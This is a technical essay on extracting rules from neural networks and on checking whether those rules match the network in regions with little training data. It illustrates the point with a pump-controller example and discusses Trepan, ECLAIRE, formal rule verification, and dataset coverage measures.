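On the pump log, this crude model has the useful side effect of generating many inputs in the hot corner, where the log has few settings. In the version of the log with 202 hot settings, 20.2% of settings have T above 60 and 22% have P above 3 and at most 6. If temperature and pressure were independent, 4.4% of settings would be in the hot corner, compared with 0.2% in the actual log. Trepan needs about 9,000 artificial inputs for its first test, so roughly 400 of them would fall there.

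Further down the tree, Trepan may lose this advantage. When the examples at a node have a significantly different distribution from those at the nodes above it, Trepan builds a new model from that node's examples alone. Suppose a node covers only pressures above 3 and at most 6. Only 2 of its 220 training examples are hot, so a new model would produce about 90 hot inputs, compared with almost 2,000 from the original model.

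Trepan also generates new combinations of familiar values much more often than new values. If the log contains no temperature above 90, the narrow bell curves will almost never produce a temperature of 120. The finished tree still assigns a class to such a setting, because a decision tree covers every possible input, but no query supports that class.

At each node, Trepan first picks the single condition that best separates the classes assigned by the network. It then tries to improve on that condition by building an "at least m of n" test, adding conditions one at a time and keeping the two best candidates at each stage. A statistical test rejects additions that barely change how the inputs divide. Trepan expands the node where it expects to gain the most fidelity, which it estimates by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the node by the share of those inputs on which the tree and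 the network disagree. It therefore tends to expand rarely reached regions later than common ones.

Trepan stops splitting a node and assigns it a class if the network gives the same answer for every input in a sufficiently large sample there. By the rule of three, 10,000 identical answers are still compatible with exceptions for up to about 0.03% of inputs. That limit applies to inputs drawn from Trepan's model, so it is little guide to how the network behaves in regions that the model seldom samples. In Craven's experiments, Trepan also stopped growing the tree at 31 tests. It then returned the version of the tree that agreed with the network most often on a tenth of the training data, which it had set aside.

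Craven compared the trees with the networks, and with trees that the standard C4.5 algorithm learned directly from the correct labels. The figures are percentages, averaged over cross-validation test sets:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.4 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 74.6 | 83.2 | 96.0 |
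| Stress in English words | 87.2 | 80.9 | 83.9 | 91.0 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| Telephone-line faults | 65.3 | 60.7 | 63.3 | 89.3 |
| Party of US representatives | 92.2 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six tasks and had between 9 and 27 tests on average. For the telephone task, each tree described the combined output of twenty networks. But at a fidelity of 89%, the tree and the network disagree on about one test example in nine. The fidelity figures also measure agreement only on examples from the same source as the training data.

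Craven then removed or changed parts of the algorithm to see which mattered. Without artificial inputs, fidelity was clearly lower for heart disease, word stress and promoters. It hardly changed for the representatives or for protein-coding DNA, which had plenty of training examples. It improved considerably on the telephone task, because the features in that task depend strongly on one another and drawing them independently had produced misleading samples.

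Craven also replaced the model of the data with uniform sampling, which makes every possible value equally likely. Fidelity fell considerably for heart disease, word stress and telephone faults. Craven explains that on the telephone task, Trepan needlessly refined the tree in sparsely populated regions. But someone looking for gaps needs the tree to be refined in those regions. Craven's fidelity scores barely reflected any improvement there because they are averages over the test data. He accepts that uniform sampling is reasonable when the goal is equal fidelity across the whole input space.

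The remaining changes were less relevant to the gaps. Updating the model of the data at each node barely changed fidelity on any task. Restricting Trepan to single-feature tests generally lowered fidelity for a given number of tests, most of all for promoters.

### Learning rules from recorded activations

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' algorithm, ECLAIRE, extracts rules from deep networks using the outputs of their hidden layers, without generating artificial inputs. It runs every training example through the network and records the class the network predicts and the outputs of each hidden layer. A standard rule learner, C5.0, then finds rules that predict that class from one hidden layer's outputs, such as "if unit 4 exceeds 0.7 and unit 9 is at most 0.2, then class A".

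These conditions refer to hidden units, so ECLAIRE translates them into conditions on the inputs. It labels each training example by whether it satisfies the hidden-unit conditions, then uses C5.0 again to learn which inputs satisfy them. It does this for every hidden layer and pools the resulting rules, which vote on the class of a new input.

Every step uses the same training examples. If the network does something odd in a region with no examples, none of the recorded activations will reflect it, and the rules will extend the pattern from neighbouring regions. ECLAIRE needs no labels other than the network's own answers, so a user could add unlabelled or made-up inputs to the examples, but the published algorithm doesn't include that step.

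The hidden layers can still reveal patterns that are hard to find from inputs and outputs alone. The researchers generated 1,000 examples with ten features between 0 and 1, and labelled each by whether exactly one of the first two features rounded to 1. The network reached 96.6% accuracy. C5.0, trained on the inputs and the network's answers, found no useful rule and had a fidelity of 53%. ECLAIRE, which used the hidden layers, reached a fidelity of 91.4%.

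On two tasks with breast-cancer data and two from particle physics, ECLAIRE's fidelity was between 87.4% and 94.7%, only slightly above that of C5.0 trained on the network's predictions. Its fidelity was far lower on a task of recognising the 26 letters, where the rules matched the network only 55.7% of the time, although the network was 95% accurate. ECLAIRE's main advantage was speed. The running time of its predecessors, DeepRED and REM-D, grows exponentially with network depth, while ECLAIRE's grows much more slowly.

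The researchers also found that ECLAIRE could discard half of the training examples and lose at most half a percentage point of fidelity. They consider this an efficient use of data, but randomly discarding half of the pump log would remove both hot-corner settings about a quarter of the time.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods describe the network exactly rather than approximately. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to convert networks whose units compute piecewise-linear functions into decision trees. The most common of these functions is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For any given pattern of ReLU units being on or off, everything before the network's final function reduces to a single linear formula. The tree has one level for each unit, which tests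 whether that unit is on, and each path ends in the linear formula for its pattern.

Such a tree gives the network's output for any input, even one far from the training data, but people can rarely read the tree. Five hidden units allow up to 2⁵ = 32 patterns, and fifty allow more than 10¹⁵. Each test also compares a weighted sum of many features with a constant, so a path doesn't translate into a rule such as "P is at most 6 and T is above 60".

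Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand, and use them to calculate how much each feature contributes to the output, overall or within a chosen region. For the pump network, temperature would contribute nothing in the hot corner. An engineer could draw the same conclusion from this as from a rule that omits temperature.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) extracts exact rules from a special kind of network. If every unit meets a stated condition, the network is equivalent to a logical formula that one can read off directly. Otherwise, the method approximates the formula and measures the difference. *Bern2Edge* (2026) also needs a particular network design, and derives rules from the shapes of the functions that the units learn. Its aim is to run compact rule sets on small devices. Both approaches are of little use for an ordinary network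 that has already been trained.

*Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) describes a procedure that starts from an existing network and a list of inputs. For each input, it finds the units that matter for the classification and derives a decision path from them. It then merges the paths into one tree. The tree therefore depends on which inputs the user supplies, so an engineer would have to think of adding hot-corner settings to the list.

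Other work improves on ECLAIRE's speed, consistency or the size of its rule sets. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) reports a fidelity of 90.3% on the ten-feature task, about the same as ECLAIRE's, but with 11 rules instead of 87. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracts rules as a logic program. Its rules were 92.6% to 94% accurate, and the networks they were extracted from were about 95% to 96% accurate. On one of the same network designs, ECLAIRE's accuracy varied from 99.5% in one cross-validation fold to about 65% in another.

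Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, come closest to testing what happens when rules have to describe the network's behaviour in sparse regions. Their method starts with 100 candidate rule sets and recombines and alters them over 200 generations, favouring those that agree most often with the network. They trained networks on medical data after removing the samples with extreme values (the tail). In most experiments they evolved the rules on real samples, but in one they used the same number of random inputs, drawn from across each feature's range and classified by the network.

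The random inputs made the rules less accurate on real samples. When the networks were trained on the middle 80% of the heart disease data, the rules' accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.5% on held-out middle samples and from 82.9% to 80.0% on the tail. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the networks have inaccurate boundaries where training data were sparse, and that the random inputs forced the rules to reproduce those boundaries.

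If so, the random inputs made the rules better at revealing the network's mistakes. Rules evolved on real samples can miss these mistakes. On the breast-cancer tail, such rules were 90.9% accurate and the network was 75.9% accurate, so they must have disagreed with it on at least 15% of those samples.

The drop in accuracy also has a simpler possible explanation. Random inputs spread the same number of points over a much larger space, so fewer fall where the real samples lie. The rules could therefore have become less accurate there even if the network had made no mistakes in the sparse regions. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because it scored the rules only on real samples.

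## Whether the rules describe the network where it has no data

Most fidelity figures have the same limitation as Kodavanti and colleagues' scores. To predict failures in a region that the training data covers poorly, an engineer needs rules that match the network there. But a test set from the same source as the training data has few or no examples from that region to check the rules on.

### What a network does beyond its data

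A network of ReLU units divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided pieces and applies a single linear formula within each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf point out in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that the outermost pieces extend to infinity. Training fits each formula to whatever data lie in or near its piece, but the network applies the formula to every input in the piece, however far it is from those data.

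Consider a second pump network. It computes a score

s = 6 − P + 0.5 × max(0, T − 60)

and outputs "safe" when s is above zero. The last term is a ReLU unit that switches on above T = 60. Suppose the log is the version with 202 hot settings, none of which has P above 6. The new network gives the same output as the original one on all 1,000 logged settings, but above T = 60 its boundary climbs by half a unit of pressure per degree. At T = 80 it classifies every pressure below 16 as safe. Training could plausibly produce this network, since nearly all the hot settings in the log are safe.

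The network's confidence does not indicate where its predictions are wrong. If the network converts s into a probability with the S-shaped function σ, it assigns a 73% probability of being safe to T = 40 and P = 5, which is safe, and 99.9% to T = 80 and P = 9, which is unsafe.

Hein and his co-authors prove a general version of this. A straight line out from the origin eventually enters one piece and stays in it. The class scores there are linear, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to distance, and the confidence approaches 100%. This happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights. Radial basis function networks instead spread their confidence almost evenly over the classes far from the data. The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

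A network's behaviour outside its training data also depends on the type of unit it uses. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3, and all three fitted that range almost exactly. Beyond it, the ReLU network roughly follows the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. The sigmoid network, built from S-shaped units, levels off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The GELU network, whose units are similar to ReLUs but smooth, grows roughly linearly in both directions and reaches about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000.

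A rule learner given only the networks' outputs between −3 and 3 would produce nearly the same rules for all three, so at least two of the rule sets would have to be wrong about their networks outside that range.

A network can also be right far from its training data. A ReLU network trained on the absolute value |x| over an interval that includes the bend extrapolates with almost no error, because the function continues in straight lines. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about diverging outputs to networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation layers, because Kang and others found that networks with high-dimensional inputs tend to drift towards one constant prediction as inputs become less familiar.

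### How a rule set can score 99% and miss the failure

Suppose a rule learner is given only the logged settings and the second pump network's outputs for them. It produces the rules "if P is at most 5.9, safe" and "if P is above 5.9, unsafe". On 1,000 new settings from the same operators, the rules and the network give different outputs for the 10 settings with pressures between 5.9 and 6, so fidelity is 99%.

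In the empty region with T between 60 and 100 and P between 6 and 10, the rules output "unsafe" everywhere. The network outputs "unsafe" only in a small triangle next to T = 60, which makes up 10% of the region, so fidelity across the region is 10%. The mistake is dangerous because an engineer who trusts the rules will conclude that the network handles high pressure correctly at any temperature.

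The 99% figure is correct for the operators' settings. Fidelity, like average error, weights each region by its share of the test inputs, so the empty region, which has none, does not affect the figure.

In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) tested surrogates, which are simple models fitted to imitate a complex one. He chose 50 points near a neural network's decision boundary and fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs around each. Only 4.3% of the test inputs lay close to the chosen point. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.109 for those inputs and 0.054 overall, so the overall average understated the error in the region the surrogate was meant to explain by about half.

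Rules can also match a network well on average but poorly on the inputs it gets wrong. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, fitted decision trees to networks' outputs on their training examples, using a simplified version of Trepan that does not query the network on extra inputs. On a task of judging whether cars are acceptable, the tree agreed with the network on 95.1% of test examples but on only 38.5% of those the network got wrong. The 38.5% figure is rough because it may be based on only 13 errors. On three larger tasks, agreement was between 3 and 11 percentage points lower on the network's errors than on the whole test set.

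### Measurements outside the training distribution

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested a surrogate on data he had kept out of training. He trained a network to predict California house prices using only the middle 80% of areas by income, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. He measured fidelity as R², the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the linear model reproduces.

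| Income group | Fidelity (R²) | Network's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 |

Fidelity fell sharply in the lowest group, although the network was still nearly as accurate there as before. In the highest group, fidelity stayed high, but the network's error almost doubled. Changes in fidelity are therefore a poor indicator of where the network fails. Part of the fall in the lowest group may come from measuring fidelity with R², which drops when the network's predictions vary less within a group, even if the absolute disagreement stays the same.

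*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a smoother decline in faithfulness. Its explainer is a sparse autoencoder, a model that describes a network's hidden activations as combinations of a few learned features. The experiment rotated and rescaled the inputs of a small ReLU network by increasing amounts. The original explainer became less faithful as the inputs moved further from the training distribution, while a version adapted to the new inputs stayed faithful.

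Neither experiment used if-then rules. A linear model is cruder than most rule sets, so Eshbaugh's figures are weak evidence of how far a good rule set's fidelity would fall.

### Querying the network inside the region

The easiest remedy is to run the network on made-up inputs from the region without data and compare its outputs with the rules. This requires no new measurements or correct labels. In the empty region of the pump example, the network's output would contradict the rule "if P is above 5.9, unsafe" for nine out of ten evenly spread inputs, so a handful of inputs is enough to show that the rule doesn't describe the network there.

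It is hard to generate inputs that are both possible and new. Burger added random noise to records from a census dataset and found that about 73% of the results broke a physical constraint, usually because a capital gain or loss had become negative. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help. Resampling real records broke none of the constraints, but it can only return existing records, so it can't reach an empty region. An engineer has to set the limits herself, for example by allowing any temperature and pressure that the pump can physically reach.

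Queries also miss small exceptions. If a rule fails only when ten particular yes/no features all have certain values, about one random query in 1,024 will reveal the failure. With thirty such features, about one in a billion will.

### Proving or refuting a rule

A formal check covers every input in a region, whether or not it contains data. For the second pump network, the rule to check is "if P is above 6, unsafe". An exception would have P above 6 and s above zero. The ReLU unit is either off or on, which leaves two cases:

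1. If it is off, T is at most 60 and s = 6 − P. Then s is negative whenever P is above 6, so there is no exception.
2. If it is on, T is above 60 and s = 6 − P + 0.5 × (T − 60). Setting T = 80 and P = 9 gives s = 7, which is an exception.

The check has refuted the rule by finding an input where the network doesn't follow it. Within each case all the conditions are linear, so a computer can solve them quickly, but the number of possible cases doubles with every additional ReLU unit.

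In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Adrian Wurm proves that deciding whether a rule is true of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete for three kinds of rule. This means that no fast method is likely to work for every network. Propositional rules combine ranges of single features, such as "P is above 6 and T is at most 60". Oblique rules can also use weighted sums of features, such as "T + 10P is above 120". M-of-n rules require at least, at most or exactly m of n conditions to hold.

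A problem is in co-NP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof that a rule is false lists which units are on and which of the rule's conditions hold, and a linear program then confirms that some input fits the list. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in co-NP. Wurm shows this by turning each logical formula into a network whose output reaches 1 only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, so the rule "the output is always below 1" is true exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast method for checking every rule would therefore quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution, which would prove that P equals NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P equals NP.

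This is the worst case. Solvers can often settle many cases at once by computing limits on the output across a whole region, splitting the region only where those limits are inconclusive. An engineer who submits a rule gets a proof, a counterexample or a timeout, and a timeout gives her no new information about the rule.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers compare such solvers. Seven tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems, with a time limit for each problem and at most six hours for a set. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The competition's format can express a propositional rule directly, as a set of ranges for the inputs and a condition on the outputs. Even so, the organisers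 call neural network verification "an open problem".

Thrun used interval proofs to verify extracted rules in the 1990s, although Wurm writes that he knew of no attempt before his own. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that extracts rules and passes them to a solver called Marabou. For each rule it tries to prove, the tool finds the training examples that satisfy the rule and limits each input to the range between its smallest and largest values in those examples. It limits the outputs of a hidden layer in the same way. If the proof fails, it narrows the limits, if necessary to a single example.

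This makes a proof more likely but can leave out the region the engineer needs to check. In the pump log, every example with P above 6 has T at most 60. Prophecy's box would stop at T = 60, and the solver would prove that the network outputs "unsafe" throughout the box. The dangerous region starts just outside it. To check that region, the engineer has to set the box's limits from the values the pump can reach instead of from the log.

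Wurm also shows that it is hard to check whether a rule set determines the output for every input. For networks that output numbers, he proves that a finite set of these three kinds of rule can determine every output only if the network computes a constant. Otherwise, the output could be altered slightly in some part of the input space without breaking any rule. This result doesn't prevent rules from fully describing a classifier like the pump network, where only the class matters.

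### Short rule sets leave out the empty regions

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that accuracy and fidelity conflict because researchers had been using rules for two incompatible purposes. He concluded that, to understand the network, researchers should ignore accuracy and judge rules by fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility, which he measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

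Fidelity and comprehensibility can conflict as well. Lal and Mithal's algorithm, NN2Rules, extracts an exact rule list from small networks whose inputs are all categories. They counted the rules for the positive class, such as an income above $50,000, and then kept only those that covered at least one training example:

| Task | All rules | Rules with training examples | Fidelity of the shorter list | Its fidelity on the network's errors |
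|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car acceptability | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

On the income task, 96% of the rules covered no training example, and dropping them lowered fidelity on the test data by less than one point. Lal and Mithal conclude that one can safely prune the list to make it easier to read. But the 12,249 discarded rules are the useful ones for finding gaps, because they show where the network predicts a high income without any training examples. There are too many to read, partly because the algorithm considers features in a fixed order, which splits some general rules into narrower ones.

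Methods that query the network also have to balance fidelity against readability. *RuleMatrix* (2018) reports that fidelity generally rose as its algorithm drew more samples, from a quarter of the training set's size to eight times that size. To keep the rules readable, the method stops adding samples once fidelity is good enough or the list exceeds a set length, for example 60 rules. An engineer could avoid part of this conflict by extracting detailed rules for one suspicious region at a time, but she would need a region in mind.

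### Rules change when the network is retrained

Zhou calls rules consistent if those from different training sessions classify the test examples the same way. By this definition, exact rules for the two pump networks are perfectly consistent on the operators' settings, but they give opposite answers at T = 80 and P = 9. An engineer who extracted rules from the first network and then retrained it could end up with the second, and her old rules would no longer match the network at points like this one, where she most needs them.

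*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared networks from different training runs, using four methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributes to the output. It found that networks with similar performance may rely on different features. The study did not extract rules, but rules that name the features a network uses would presumably also differ between runs.

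Extraction adds further variation. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) measured the similarity between pairs of extracted decision trees on a diabetes task. With 2,000 samples, similarity was 0.52 for its own method and 0.22 for an older one. In one of Burger's experiments, redrawing the sample around a data point changed the feature with the largest weight in 8% of 250 explanations, while average disagreement with the original model stayed the same to three significant figures. A good fidelity score therefore doesn't show that the same features would have the most weight in another run.

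If several retrained networks have different rules for the same region, the training data don't determine the answer there, but networks that agree may still share a mistake.

### Inputs without readable conditions

An engineer can understand the pump rules because she knows what temperature and pressure mean. A rule about an image might require pixel 312 to be darker than 0.4, which doesn't help her decide what to photograph next. Prophecy's rules for handwritten digits refer to hidden units, and knowing that unit 31 is off doesn't help her either.

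Snyder and Vishwanath (2019), in *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, translate a ReLU network into "and" and "or" combinations of simpler classifiers, the simplest of which are linear. The translation gives the same class as the network for every possible input. To learn what a part does without reading its conditions, they run labelled images through it and record which digits it accepts.

One of Snyder and Vishwanath's networks had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. It was 100% accurate on the training images but only 78% accurate on the test images. One part of the circuit served to exclude fours. With this part in place, the network misclassified none of the training fours but 45% of the test fours. Snyder and Vishwanath concluded that the part had memorised the training fours. They trained a replacement for it on the same data, which reduced the error on fours to 9% and raised overall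 test accuracy to 83%.

This work used the network's logic to find and repair a generalisation failure, but it depended on labelled test images of fours, so the failure was in a region that already had data. The circuit is exact for every image, but "excludes fours" only describes what the part does with the digits that the researchers showed it. They would need examples of an unfamiliar kind of image before they could say what the part does with it.

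## Counting training data under each rule to find poorly covered regions

Counting the training examples in a region takes no solver, no queries to the network and no labels. This is the second of Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's two suggestions, and an engineer can carry it out in four steps:

1. List the regions, starting from the conditions of the extracted rules.
2. Count the support of each region.
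3. Estimate how often inputs will fall in each region once the network is in use.
4. Flag the regions that have too little support for the use they will get.

The first step gives only two regions for the pump network. The rule "if P is at most 6, safe" has a support of 820, and the rule for higher pressures has a support of 180. Neither region seems short of data, even though only two of the 820 settings are in the hot corner, so the engineer has to subdivide the low-pressure region before counting.

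Subdividing by one feature at a time isn't enough. In the version of the log with 202 hot settings, 200 of them are at low pressure. Splitting the 820 settings at T = 60 gives groups of 618 and 202, and splitting them at P = 3 gives 600 and 220. All four numbers look healthy. The corner appears only when she makes both splits together, as in this table, which adds an invented forecast for an automatic controller:

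| Region | Support in the log | Forecast per 1,000 inputs in use |
|---|---|---|
| T at most 60, P at most 3 | 400 | 300 |
| T at most 60, P above 3 and at most 6 | 218 | 300 |
| T at most 60, P above 6 | 180 | 150 |
| T above 60, P at most 3 | 200 | 130 |
| T above 60, P above 3 and at most 6 (the hot corner) | 2 | 100 |
| T above 60, P above 6 | 0 | 20 |

She would flag the last two rows. Cool settings at moderate pressure will also be more common in use than in the log, but 218 examples are probably enough for such a simple region, so she has to look at the count as well as the ratio. The forecast can come from a simulator, an operating plan or a few weeks of recorded inputs, which don't need labels.

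A low count is a reason to check a region, but it doesn't prove that the network fails there. For example, the original pump network correctly outputs "unsafe" for hot settings at high pressure, even though the log contains no such settings.

The counts also depend on where she puts the splits. The extracted rules supply only the split at P = 6, so she has to choose the ones at P = 3 and T = 60. Wide bands can merge a gap with its well-covered neighbours, while very narrow bands contain so few examples that every band looks like a gap.

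### Searching for the corners

With a dozen features, there are too many combinations to check by hand. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) automates the search for poorly covered combinations. The method divides each feature into a few categories. A pattern fixes the categories of some features and leaves the others open, so "T above 60, any pressure" is a pattern with one condition. A pattern's support is the number of examples that match it, and the pattern is uncovered if its support is below a chosen threshold.

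Adding a condition to a pattern can never raise its support, so every narrower version of an uncovered pattern is also uncovered. A full list would therefore repeat the same gap many times. Asudeh and his co-authors list only the maximal uncovered patterns, those whose support reaches the threshold when any single condition is removed.

With a threshold of 30, the pump log has exactly two gaps. The hot corner has a support of 2, which rises to 202 without the pressure condition and to 220 without the temperature condition. The region with T above 60 and P above 6 has a support of 0, which rises to 202 or 180 when one of the conditions is removed. The search doesn't require a network, but the network's rules then show that it outputs "safe" in the first gap and "unsafe" in the second.

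Asudeh and colleagues give three search algorithms. The first starts from the most general pattern and adds conditions, stopping along each branch when it reaches an uncovered pattern. The second starts from the most specific patterns and combines them, adding their counts. The third, DeepDiver, adds conditions until it finds an uncovered pattern, then removes conditions until it reaches a maximal one. It can then skip every pattern broader or narrower than the one it found, since none of those can be maximal.

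No algorithm can list all the maximal uncovered patterns quickly in every case, because there can be an enormous number of them. Suppose a dataset has 20 records with 20 yes/no features, and each record has a "yes" for one feature only, and no two records share that feature. With a threshold of 11, this dataset has 184,776 maximal uncovered patterns.

One test on real data used the COMPAS dataset, which contains demographic and criminal records of 6,889 people. The test covered sex, age group, race and marital status, with a threshold of 10. Each category passed on its own, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of them with only two conditions. One pattern was widowed Hispanic people. The dataset included two, both repeat offenders.

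Asudeh and colleagues then trained a decision tree to predict reoffending from the same four features. Its accuracy was 76% on a random test set. When they removed all Hispanic women from the training data, overall accuracy stayed at 76%, but accuracy on a test group of 20 Hispanic women was below 50%. Similar experiments gave 39% for women in the "other races" category and 59% for men in it. These two groups had equally little support, so the count alone didn't determine the tree's accuracy. They suggest that the men's records were more like the rest of the training data.

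Adding Hispanic women back to the training data raised accuracy for that group, with the improvement slowing at about 40 examples. That is near the rule of thumb of 30 that the paper takes from statistics, and within the 20 to 50 that the survey researcher Seymour Sudman recommended for each minor subgroup. Twenty test subjects are too few to set a threshold, and a safety-critical system may need a much higher one. Even if a network made no errors on 30 new examples from a region, its error rate there could still be about 10%, by the rule of three.

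### Why most of the input space is empty

Twenty yes/no features have 1,048,576 combinations, so a thousand training examples leave at least 99.9% of them empty. Twenty continuous features, each divided into ten bands, have 10²⁰ combinations.

Patterns with fewer conditions are easier to cover. If 1,000 examples split evenly on every feature, a pattern with four conditions has about 62 examples, one with five has 31, and one with six has 16. With a threshold of 50, every pattern with five conditions would count as uncovered even in this ideal dataset.

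Asudeh and colleagues found something similar in 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 features, using the same threshold. Of several thousand maximal uncovered patterns, most had five or six conditions, fewer than forty had two, and only one had a single condition. Most of the long patterns are uncovered because the dataset is small, whereas the short ones describe large regions that 1,000 listings could easily have covered. It makes sense to start with the short patterns, though this would miss a failure that depends on six features at once.

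Domain constraints remove many of the remaining patterns. An expert can write validation rules that exclude impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man in the paper's example. On the COMPAS data, the researchers excluded patterns with unknown marital status and patterns that combined an age under 20 with any marital status other than single.

That second exclusion is risky, because some people do marry before 20. The pump's operators might likewise call high pressure in a hot pump impossible, because they always prevent it. Physical limits are a safer guide. If a relief valve opens at P = 10, the engineer can ignore everything above 10, but she has to keep the hot corner.

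The same filter would help with the 12,249 income rules for which Lal and Mithal found no training examples. Someone who knows the census could discard the rules whose conditions no person can satisfy, then rank the rest by how many people they might cover.

### Comparing the training data with data from use

Software testers have long faced the same problem of too many combinations. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cite studies showing that one or two parameters cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures involve three or more. Testers therefore concentrate on small combinations. Twenty yes/no features form 190 pairs, each with four possible combinations of values, so there are only 760 to check.

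Combinatorial coverage is the share of these combinations that appear at least once. In the draft's example, four yes/no parameters have 24 pairwise combinations, and a small test set contains 19 of them, or 79%. Engineers used their own judgement to write a set of nearly 7,500 tests for a NASA spacecraft, and the researchers found that the set did not cover even all the pairs. In ordinary software, small combinations have been found to cause most failures, but this may not hold for neural networks because they can combine all their inputs at once.

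Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) turned coverage into a comparison between datasets. If U is the set of combinations that occur in use and D is the set that occurs in the training data, the measure is

number of combinations in U but not in D / number of combinations in U

The measure is 0 if the training data contain every combination that occurs in use, and 1 if they contain none. It considers only the combinations that occur in use, rather than every conceivable one, so no expert is needed to exclude impossible combinations.

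Suppose a week of the pump controller's records contains all six combinations of temperature and pressure bands. The training log contains five of them, so the measure is 1/6, or about 17%. The missing combination is high pressure in a hot pump. The hot corner doesn't count as missing because the log has two examples of it.

Comparing frequencies would reveal the gap. Kuhn and colleagues also let the user flag any combination that is more common in one dataset than in the other by a chosen factor. In 1,000 inputs, the controller would enter the hot corner 100 times, compared with twice in the log, so any factor below 50 would flag it. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) later introduced combination frequency differencing, a method built on such counts, for use in machine learning.

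Neither version can find a combination that both datasets lack. The NIST draft gives the example of a vehicle simulation that includes snow under cloudy skies and dry weather under sunny skies, but never snow under sunny skies.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, checked whether missing combinations predict errors. They were responding to critics who argued that dividing inputs into categories creates a space where natural inputs are sparse, and that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural inputs. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits, then tested it on 10,000 images rotated by each of several angles. Four features described each image: the digit, whether the digit contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its position in a map learned by an autoencoder, a network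 that compresses and reconstructs images. An image counted as uncovered if any pair of its feature values never occurred together among the upright images.

| Rotation | Uncovered images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 375 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 2,126 | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

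The network did worse on uncovered images at every angle, so a missing pair is a useful warning. But most of the network's errors were on covered images, about 93% at 30° and about 65% at 90°. Rotating a digit changes it in ways that these four features barely capture.

The overall measure did worse than the image-by-image version. The share of combinations in the rotated images that were missing from the upright ones was 7% both at 15°, where accuracy was 95%, and at 75°, where accuracy was 20%. The reverse measure, the share of upright combinations missing from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell, but someone looking for gaps in training data needs the first measure.

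Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error without the autoencoder's map among the features. The features also included the correct digit, which would be unknown for new images once the model is in use. Low frequency is also an unreliable guide to performance. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports from a pilot study that skewed data can raise performance as well as lower it.

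### Rules from a flight-control network

In 2004, Darrah, Taylor and Skias, in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, applied rule extraction to a network used in flight control. NASA had worked with Boeing and several research groups on a flight-control system that could adapt to damage, and had tested it on a heavily modified F-15. One network, trained in advance, gave baseline estimates of how the aircraft responds to its controls. A second kept learning in flight so that it could adjust to problems such as a failed actuator. Because tests before take-off couldn't establish how the second network would behave after it had learned more, the researchers wanted to know whether rules could help to verify it.

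This second network, a dynamic cell structure, consists of cells that each have a reference point in the input space. Every input belongs to the cell with the nearest reference point. Training moves these points and can add cells.

The researchers adapted their algorithm from the one McGarry and his co-authors had used on radial basis function networks:

1. Train the network and record which cell each training input belongs to.
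2. Group the inputs by cell.
3. For each group, find the smallest and largest value of every input variable.
4. Join these ranges with "and" to form the rule's antecedent.
5. Use the cell's class as the conclusion or, if the outputs are numbers, the range of each output in the group.

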